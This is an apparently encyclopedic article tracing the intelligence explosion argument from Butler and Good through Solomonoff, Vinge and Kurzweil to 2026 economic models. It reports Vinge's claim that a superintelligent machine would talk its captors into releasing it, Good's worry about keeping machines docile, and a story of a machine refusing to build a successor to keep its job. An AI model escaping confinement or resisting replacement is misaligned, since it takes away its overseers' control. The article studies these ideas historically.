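# The intelligence explosion argument in the technology industry and economics

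## What the argument says and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines repeatedly design better machines, leaving human ability far behind. The argument that a sufficiently capable machine would start one dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good in the annual *Advances in Computers*. Good offered it as speculation, and for decades it circulated mostly in science fiction and among small groups of enthusiasts.

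By late 2026 the argument had reached investors and finance officials. On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here" (Clark, *Import AI 477*, 2026). Nine days later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale. One of the risks to investors it lists, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), is that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

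### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument takes a single sentence in the original. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses any person at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. Such a machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, and a better one than itself.
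4. The new machine can repeat the step, and so can each of its successors.

Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, he added, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in a book excerpt on Bookmate). Good does not state the fourth premise, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats it as implicit. Without it, the argument leads to only one better machine.

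The third step is sounder than it may look. If a machine is a better designer than any person, it can improve on its own design, because people produced that design. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, which the first one designed.

Good goes from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen, but somebody has to put the machine to work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI research being automatable and actually being automated. AI research is automatable once AI systems can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. AI research automation is the actual replacement of human work in AI research and development. Companies might still employ people to do automatable research, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

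A larger gap concerns the size of the improvements. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the second manages 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. All four premises hold, since every machine improves on its designer and the series never ends. But there is no intelligence explosion, because every machine in the series is less than 22% better than the first.

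So Good's argument depends on an unstated premise that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Economists use the term "diminishing returns to research" when each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, if the returns diminish steeply enough, Good is wrong that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He is also wrong if progress is held back by a lack of something that a cleverer designer cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments.

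### The missing premise as an equation

Most recent models of the process express the missing premise in one line:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is the rate at which ability improves. On the right, *A* is the current level of ability, *k* is a constant that sets the initial pace, and *r* is the exponent, which measures how much a better machine speeds up further improvement. Economists call *r* an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one of its inputs changes by 1%. Here, if ability rises by 1%, the rate of improvement rises by about *r* percent.

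Suppose a machine needs 12 months to double its ability. To double again, it must gain twice as much, so the time it needs depends on how much faster it now improves. At a power of 0.5, it improves 1.41 times as fast as before, and the second doubling takes about 17 months. At a power of 1, it improves twice as fast and again needs 12 months. At a power of 1.5, it improves 2.83 times as fast and needs about 8.5 months.

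| Power *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time to complete ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | about 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | about 40 months |

Ten doublings multiply ability by 1,024. The intervals in the bottom row shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. In this calculation, ability passes every finite level before those 41 months are over.

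In the top row, where the power is below 1, ability still grows without limit and reaches a thousand times its starting level within a long human lifetime, so this result does not quite refute Good. But there is no explosion. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, and society has decades to notice.

Ord derives the power for a version in which AI does all the research and the supply of computing resources stays fixed. Better AI then amounts to more research labour, which raises research output, though less than proportionally if researchers duplicate one another's work. Progress also becomes harder as the easy ideas are used up. The power is therefore 1, plus the elasticity of research output to labour, minus a penalty for ideas becoming harder to find. It exceeds 1 exactly when the elasticity is larger than the penalty, which is Good's missing premise in numerical form.

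The power may change over time. In models by Cunningham and colleagues, it can fall as human judgement, data or computing capacity becomes scarce relative to everything else. A short period of acceleration might then give way to ordinary growth. Measurements of the power for AI research are recent and disputed.

"Ability" is also hard to define. There is no agreed scale on which one machine is twice as intelligent as another, and the power depends on the scale. Many models use efficiency instead, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by one simple measure, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a doubling of efficiency roughly every nine months, which makes the 12 months in the example plausible. But this doubling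 rate is not evidence of a high power, because companies were adding researchers and chips throughout. Ord also objects that such models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and leave out the gains in intelligence that gave the idea its name.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects ability to become infinite. A real process would hit some ceiling first, much as a population that grows exponentially eventually runs short of food. It would have trouble keeping up with the shrinking doubling times. At a power of 1.5, the twentieth doubling takes about 12 hours, and somebody or something still has to train and test each new system. Ord proves that ability cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time from one machine to its successor shrinks towards zero. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. If the rate of improvement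 equals ability multiplied by its own logarithm, for instance, the proportional growth rate keeps rising for ever. The standard equation cannot represent this kind of growth, because every power above 1 produces both faster-than-exponential growth and a date at which the curve becomes vertical.

### Neighbouring terms

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. Writers differ on how much of the work the AI must do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full RSI as AI systems being able to build their successors entirely by themselves. Ord applies the term to the whole range, from humans doing nearly all the work to humans doing none, and includes cases where the gains soon taper off. The loosest usage that Cunningham and colleagues found covers almost any technology, since people have long used tools to make better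 tools.

They base their analysis on a narrower concept, self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. In the equation, this means a power above 1. RSI can go on for years without such acceleration, as the top row of the table shows. AI progress may also speed up for a while simply because companies buy more chips, even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

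The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the term *technological singularity* in 1993 for the point past which greater-than-human intelligence drives change and present models of the future fail. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the concept, although his argument is about machine design rather than the limits of prediction. "Singularity" also has a mathematical sense, the date at which a curve such as the one for power 1.5 becomes vertical. Clark quoted Vinge in Bangkok but used the word more loosely, for a time when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace. Someone can believe that such a time has begun without believing that the power exceeds 1.

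The economist William Nordhaus used the term *economic singularity* for a boundary after which information technology and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. *Explosive growth* means economic growth far above the historical range, with the threshold often set at 30% a year. In formal models, it means growth whose rate keeps rising. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The IMF's managing director expects a much smaller effect. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade, leaving output roughly 5% higher by the end than it would otherwise have been.

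A jump in machine ability need not produce a jump in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most paid work requires, and the narrow ones could improve much faster. Economists also point to weak links, which are tasks that nobody can automate or speed up and that limit total output however productive other tasks become. If a machine designs a drug in an afternoon but the clinical trial still takes six years, the drug still takes about six years to reach patients. Economists who look for signs of an economic singularity therefore track total factor productivity rather than scores on AI tests. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is economists' usual measure of technical progress.

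### Three uses of "intelligence explosion"

Good's own use of the phrase sets no timetable. Machines improve machines, and human ability ends up far behind.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict mathematical sense, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Only the bottom row of the table meets that definition. The definition is convenient in a model, but hardly anyone predicts that this will literally happen, so a person who says "there will be no intelligence explosion" in this sense has conceded very little.

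In policy, the term now refers mainly to speed. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, uses it to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The paper also describes a different route from Good's. It argues that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. On this account, a machine only has to match a competent researcher and be easy to copy, whereas Good's had to surpass every human thinker.

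A policy-style explosion does not require a power above 1. With a power of 0.5, four doublings take about seven years. If automation made research ten times as fast overnight, the same four doublings would take less than nine months. Each doubling would still take longer than the last, so the burst would fade. Someone who holds that AI research has sharply diminishing returns can therefore reject the strict version and still have reason to worry about the policy version. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering one of these claims with evidence about another.

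Fairly distinct groups still disagree about whether machines can take over AI research at all, whether that research speeds itself up enough to overcome its own diminishing returns, and whether the rest of the economy would speed up too if it did. Fiction writers and mathematicians proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and a circle of believers in Silicon Valley adopted it from the 1990s. Most computer scientists and technology executives rejected it. Most economists expected ordinary growth to continue, but a few took explosive growth seriously enough to model it. AI companies took up the argument between 2015 and 2026. In September 2026, the introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* described the belief as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

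## Fiction writers and mathematicians who first proposed it, 1863 to 1993

Writers imagined machines replacing humanity a century before Good did. The earliest versions lacked his central step, in which the machines do the designing.

### Machines that evolve

Samuel Butler, an Englishman who spent four years in New Zealand, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out and applied its theory to machinery. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, he first wrote a dialogue for and against Darwin's theory for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The Press then published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, under the pseudonym Cellarius.

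Butler treated engineering as a kind of breeding. People keep the machines that serve them best, so machines evolve through their usefulness to people as animals evolve through natural selection, but much faster. People also keep adding self-regulating devices, which Butler predicted would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He wrote that in the course of ages people would become the inferior race and live much as horses and dogs do, well fed and kindly treated.

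Butler noted that machines already helped to make other machines. He joked about "a fertile union between two steam engines", but he thought the day when machines would reproduce by themselves was very remote. The letter therefore describes no process that speeds up as machines improve. Butler did see why people might find it hard to stop developing them. He called for the destruction of every machine, then added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

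In a preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler says he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865 and again for the novel. A writer in the story argues that the slight consciousness of present machines does not rule out greater consciousness in later ones, since a mollusc is not very conscious either.

John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), published in the magazine *Amazing Stories*, supplied the step that Butler had left out, in which machines build more capable machines. In the twenty-sixth century, aliens attack an Earth whose machines do all the work. The machines pool their knowledge and within a day build F-1, which is more capable than any of them. F-1 builds F-2 and burns out its own generators in doing so. F-2 declares the generators not worth repairing because its own type is better. F-2 then makes a being of pure energy, which sends the aliens home.

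This is the same chain of designers as in Good's argument, but it appeared 33 years earlier and takes only days. Campbell also included a failure of control, in which the first energy being that F-2 makes fires on its maker, and F-2 has to destroy it and try again. But the machines stay loyal to people throughout, and the aliens wipe out humanity. The machines also need human help, because Campbell gave them perfect logic but left the intuitive leaps to people. F-1 gets its crucial idea from a man musing about hydrogen atoms.

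Like Campbell, S. Fowler Wright wrote about machine evolution. His story *Automata* (1929) warned of its long-term consequences, as *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes. But Campbell gained unusual influence over what other authors wrote when he took over the magazine *Astounding* in 1937.

### From Turing to Good

Butler's idea reached computing through Alan Turing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on a BBC radio programme from Manchester, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to surpass people quickly, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon*. His argument relied on accumulated learning rather than on machines that redesign themselves.

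The word "singularity" comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, which the American Mathematical Society published in May 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, and he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline (Ulam 1957).

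Von Neumann probably meant technology in general, not machine intelligence. That was his worry in the essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which argued that industry had always had more territory to expand into and that this safety margin had run out.

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. His footnotes trace the idea of an "explosive" development in science to a book review he published in 1951 and an IBM research report of 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained how he thought engineers would bring about such a development. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People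 could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

Good's argument assumes that getting from an ordinary human mind to an extraordinary one takes little further effort. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. In a footnote he raised the opposite possibility, that a brain above a certain size becomes impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. He found other explanations for the limits of human brains more acceptable, and thought any ceiling on machine intelligence was unlikely.

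In a bracketed note at the end of the essay, his editor objected that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. This is an early version of the objection that economists make today about diminishing returns.

Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. He wanted the world to end up with a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines might meet at a summit and decide to merge.

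### What Good thought the machine was worth

Most of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is about the brain, memory and meaning. Good described the intelligence explosion in a few lines near the start, then turned immediately to cost, partly to answer an objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

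To estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine, Good started with C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good reasoned that the machine must be worth far more than one clever man, so he proposed a value a million times as high, a "megakeynes", or £100,000 trillion. He doubted that anyone would advance more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, towards building it. Simulating a whole human brain and body, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, would cost about $100 billion, over 300 times that sum at the exchange rate of the day.

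On these figures, spending a millikeynes breaks even when it buys a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine could either give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant. If the bad outcome is as likely and as large as the good one, the expected value is zero, so Good's case for spending the money depends on his confidence that people could keep the machine docile.

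The paper also deals with a machine that has its own interests. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good was now less precise about the date than in 1962, writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but he was more accurate about how such machines might work. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn through positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language easily. He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons with microscopic radio transmitters.

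Good moved to Virginia Tech in 1967. He advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to *I. J. Good* in the online guide You On AI. In the film, the ship's computer kills most of the crew.

Good later became much more pessimistic about ultraintelligent machines. He was a Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a personal degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. According to a chapter by James Barrat on Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which Barrat later made public, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines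 from taking over.

### Solomonoff's forecast

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of prediction, attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. His paper *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) expressed the intelligence explosion as a set of equations.

Solomonoff started from a machine that matches a human at problem solving in a few fields, including computer science, rather than from an ultraintelligent one. Training the first such machine is expensive, but its owners can copy its memory into the next one at little cost. Solomonoff estimated that ten thousand copies would roughly equal the whole computer science community, and that building them would take about ten years. GovAI described the same route to an intelligence explosion in 2026.

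His model has three quantities. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is *c*. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers, on a scale where 1 buys the equivalent of the entire human community in a year at starting prices. He assumed that

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

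The first equation means that the community grows by however many machines the money buys. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. With the human community alone, the price of computing halved about every four years, which sets *A* at roughly 0.17. A community twice as large would halve it every two years. Together the equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A}{2}\left(c^2 - 1\right) + R$$

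As the community grows, the squared term dominates, so the power *r* from the standard equation approaches 2. The power depends on the scale used to measure progress, and the same model has a power of 1.5 if one uses computing power per dollar instead. Both powers are above 1, so in the model the community becomes infinite at a definite date.

In 1985, Solomonoff estimated that the hardware for one human brain cost $10 million. If the cost kept halving, hardware for ten thousand brains would cost about $100 million after 40 years. Spending $10 million a year on machine researchers from then on would make *R* 0.1, and the community would become infinite after about 11 years, in 2036. The wait changes much less than the spending does. Ten times the spending would shorten it to 4.6 years, and a tenth of the spending would lengthen it to 21.5 years.

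He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, so he did not take this one literally. He predicted instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He asked readers to imagine that relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers had all arrived in a single year.

The result depends mostly on the second equation, which implies that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research, four years' work by the original community, however many halvings came before. The model therefore leaves out diminishing returns to research. Solomonoff acknowledged that prices would keep falling only if people discovered new technologies, and that his confidence in those technologies was "a faith based on performance of the past".

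The 2025 date also depends on the software being ready by then. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. In an afterthought, he conceded that brain-scale hardware might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed. But he thought he had overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the community by at least the same factor, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far better than separate scientists.

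### Vinge's singularity

The novelist Vernor Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

Vinge's column started from a problem for novelists. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history becomes as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. A writer who wanted to set a comprehensible story more than a century ahead therefore needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back.

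Ten years later he made the case to a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single intelligence
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
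- biological improvement of the human mind

He called the second and third routes intelligence amplification and thought them much easier than pure AI, because they build on human minds, which already work. His singularity is broader than Good's explosion, because the smarter-than-human intelligence driving progress could be a person using a very good computer. He also distinguished it from von Neumann's singularity, which he took to be about ordinary technical progress.

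Vinge used an analogy to argue that change would be fast. Natural selection tests adaptations through the survival or death of animals, while people can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds on faster hardware, he argued, would outpace people by a similar margin. The analogy makes a large change plausible, but it gives no rate of improvement and does not address diminishing returns.

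Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

The predicted dates came mainly from trends in hardware, about which experts disagreed. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people had assumed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

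He also described what failure would look like. If people could not automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, its progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful computers that never woke up.

Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but ignored its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he argued, would not remain anyone's tool. He expected confinement to fail, just as a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would sooner or later talk them into opening the door. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous models. For the same reason, he expected laws against the technology only to ensure that somebody else got it first.

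### Why so few people took it up

In 1965 Good called it "curious" that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and he named Bowden as a highly intelligent person who had overlooked it. He returned to the subject in 1970 in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, where he proposed an association to study what such machines would mean. Apparently no other article cited that discussion until 2012.

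In the 1980s Nils Nilsson, a prominent AI researcher, wrote that many AI scientists believed machines would inevitably surpass human mental abilities, but his article was about employment and income. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, surveyed the field's social effects through four applications: expert systems, image processing, robotics and language understanding. Many researchers thus accepted Good's first premise, that people can build such a machine, while the public discussion focused on products that were already moving from research into use.

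The computers of the time gave them little reason to go further. In 1962 Good could cite programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems in geometry. Attempts at self-improvement, the ability that mattered most for his argument, went badly. By Solomonoff's account, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, successful in several other areas, could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. Such failures and Good's missed date of 1978 probably made an explosion look remote, but neither is documented as a reason why researchers ignored the argument.

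Solomonoff's five-page paper probably also drew less attention because it appeared in *Human Systems Management*, a journal that few AI researchers or economists had reason to read. His standing may have counted against him too. Grace Solomonoff (2026) writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he championed probability in AI during decades when it was unpopular.

Economists of the period wrote little about the argument. None seems to have responded to Good or Solomonoff, even though Good took his valuation of Keynes from a lecture on economic growth and Solomonoff's equations amount to a small growth model. It is more likely that economists never came across the argument than that they rejected it.

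Vinge had more readers, particularly in science fiction and online circles. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's examples of "singularity" from the next few years come largely from the genre's magazines and novels, as one would expect. In a 1994 example, a writer for *Science Fiction Eye* describes enthusiasm for the Singularity as an illness whose victims find microelectronics boring and genetic engineering obsolete. A version of Vinge's NASA paper, *Technological Singularity*, also appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine popular with early internet users. In his introduction, the writer Stewart Brand noted that people often named Vinge's story *True Names* (1981) as an inspiration to the pioneers of online computing.

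## The early believers in Silicon Valley, 1993 to 2014

In the 1990s the people who took Vinge's singularity most seriously found one another on the internet. Many were Extropians, members of a movement that began in California and hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Their mailing list included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, from his teens, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. All three later wrote at length about intelligence explosions. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil put a page about the Singularity online in early 2001, members quoted long passages from it in posts such as *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*.

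The group made two quite different arguments. Kurzweil extrapolated long trends in computing, while Yudkowsky asked what would happen once a program could improve itself. Most of Yudkowsky's argument, unlike Kurzweil's, would have held even if chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2001.

### Kurzweil's case from trends

Kurzweil had become known for speech recognition, electronic keyboards and machines that read printed text aloud. He explained on the website Edge that he started modelling trends because an invention has to make sense in the world when it is finished, perhaps three or four years after the work begins.

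Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, turned this habit into a general theory. The theory holds that progress speeds up because each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, and because success attracts more money. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another and overall progress continues. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth such method in computing. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

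His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, going back to the machines that processed the 1890 US census. The computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. If *C* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and *y* is the year, the curve he fitted is

$$\log_{10} C = 6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} - 11$$

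This gives about one calculation a day for 1900, 2.5 billion a second for 2000 and 10¹⁶ a second for 2023. Kurzweil put the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. So $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. Even if his estimate for the brain was ten times too low, these dates would be less than four years later, because on his trend the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year.

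Kurzweil also offered a model to explain why the curve bends upwards. In it, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing available. This is the standard equation with a power of 1, which produces steady doubling without acceleration. To get acceleration, he assumed that spending on computers also grows exponentially. The acceleration therefore comes from an outside input, whereas Good's argument needs acceleration that sustains itself.

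Kurzweil (2005) dated the Singularity to 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. The computers built in a single year would then perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much, and a year's production would be a billion times as powerful as all those brains. Kurzweil chose the later date because he did not think the events of the early 2030s would be profound enough.

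AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why Kurzweil's threshold should be a billion times human capacity, when equalling human capacity would already be hugely disruptive. His argument has a larger gap on software. He acknowledged that hardware was not enough and expected researchers to copy the brain's methods, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. But he never showed that they would finish by the time the hardware was ready.

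Kurzweil included Good's feedback loop, predicting that a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and a thousand times as fast as today's, would work out how to make themselves more intelligent still. But his predicted dates do not depend on the loop. He also did not expect people to be left behind, because microscopic robots in the bloodstream would connect human brains to machines, and he counted the resulting intelligence as human. The Los Angeles Times used this prediction in the headline of its 2006 review of the book, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*.

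### Joy's alarm

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found Kurzweil's forecasts believable and was horrified by them. In April 2000 he published *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired magazine. He feared robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) because all three might copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research.

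Joy had helped build the industry, so nobody could dismiss him as an outsider. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that he had looked at technology in isolation and ignored the institutions that shape and slow it. Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy but usually defended his view that the technologies were feasible. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 25 years.

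### How Kurzweil's forecasts turned out

The hardware forecasts were too optimistic, though not wildly so. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and they did so in 2012. The $1,000 computer he expected to match it by 2023 did not arrive. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card released in late 2022, cost $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, nearly 400 times fewer per dollar than he had forecast. Kurzweil had assumed that simpler arithmetic would be enough, and in the card's low-precision modes the shortfall is a factor of a few dozen. Standard calculations per dollar had doubled roughly every 19 months since 2000, but his curve required them to double every year or faster.

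Kurzweil's predictions about AI itself were more accurate. In 2001 he predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. Developers train today's language models in much the same way, without copying the brain. He also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's. Most experts once thought human-level AI by then was far-fetched. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites forecasts of 2031 for fully automated AI programmers and 2033 for strong general AI.

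Kurzweil's economic predictions were his least accurate. In January 2001, with technology shares already falling, he wrote that the growth of the 1990s was not a bubble. He argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, that recessions would be shallow and short, and that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth. The S&P 500 share index fell by about 40% by October 2002 and did not reach three times its January 2001 level until 2021. FAI finds that between 2002 and 2024, annual growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

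*The Singularity Is Near* repeated the claim that accelerating technology would accelerate income growth, but according to FAI it gave no growth forecast of its own beyond figures from the World Bank. The economist Arnold Kling proposed a test on Econlib in 2005. He wrote that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, growth would have made worries about debt and pension costs trivial. According to FAI, output per person rose from roughly $44,000 to $70,000, a factor of 1.6. The earlier figure seems to be in 2005 prices, so the factor after adjusting for inflation is probably nearer 1.3.

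Kurzweil acknowledged the puzzle in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His explanation, which FAI quotes, is that official statistics miss the value of free or very cheap digital products. He estimated that social media alone gives American users more than $1 trillion of benefit a year, against about $36 billion of advertising revenue counted in output. Even if that is right, counting the benefit would have added only about 5% to American output in 2019, far too little to support a forecast of accelerating growth. FAI adds that benefits nobody pays for cannot be taxed, so they would not help reduce the public debt.

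### Yudkowsky's case from feedback

At seventeen, Yudkowsky used to ask people what would happen to Moore's law once computers were doing the research. He later asked Kurzweil a version of the question. Kurzweil's chart showed computing power growing along its historical trend even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going.

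Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should speed it up. If researchers run on the computers they design, the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. This is the standard equation with an exponent of 2. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls the exchange but does not take the 36 months literally. By then he also thought new chips would hardly matter, because a program could improve much faster by rewriting its own code, or by renting or stealing time on existing computers.

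The central question of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" is how much ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. It doubled only every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

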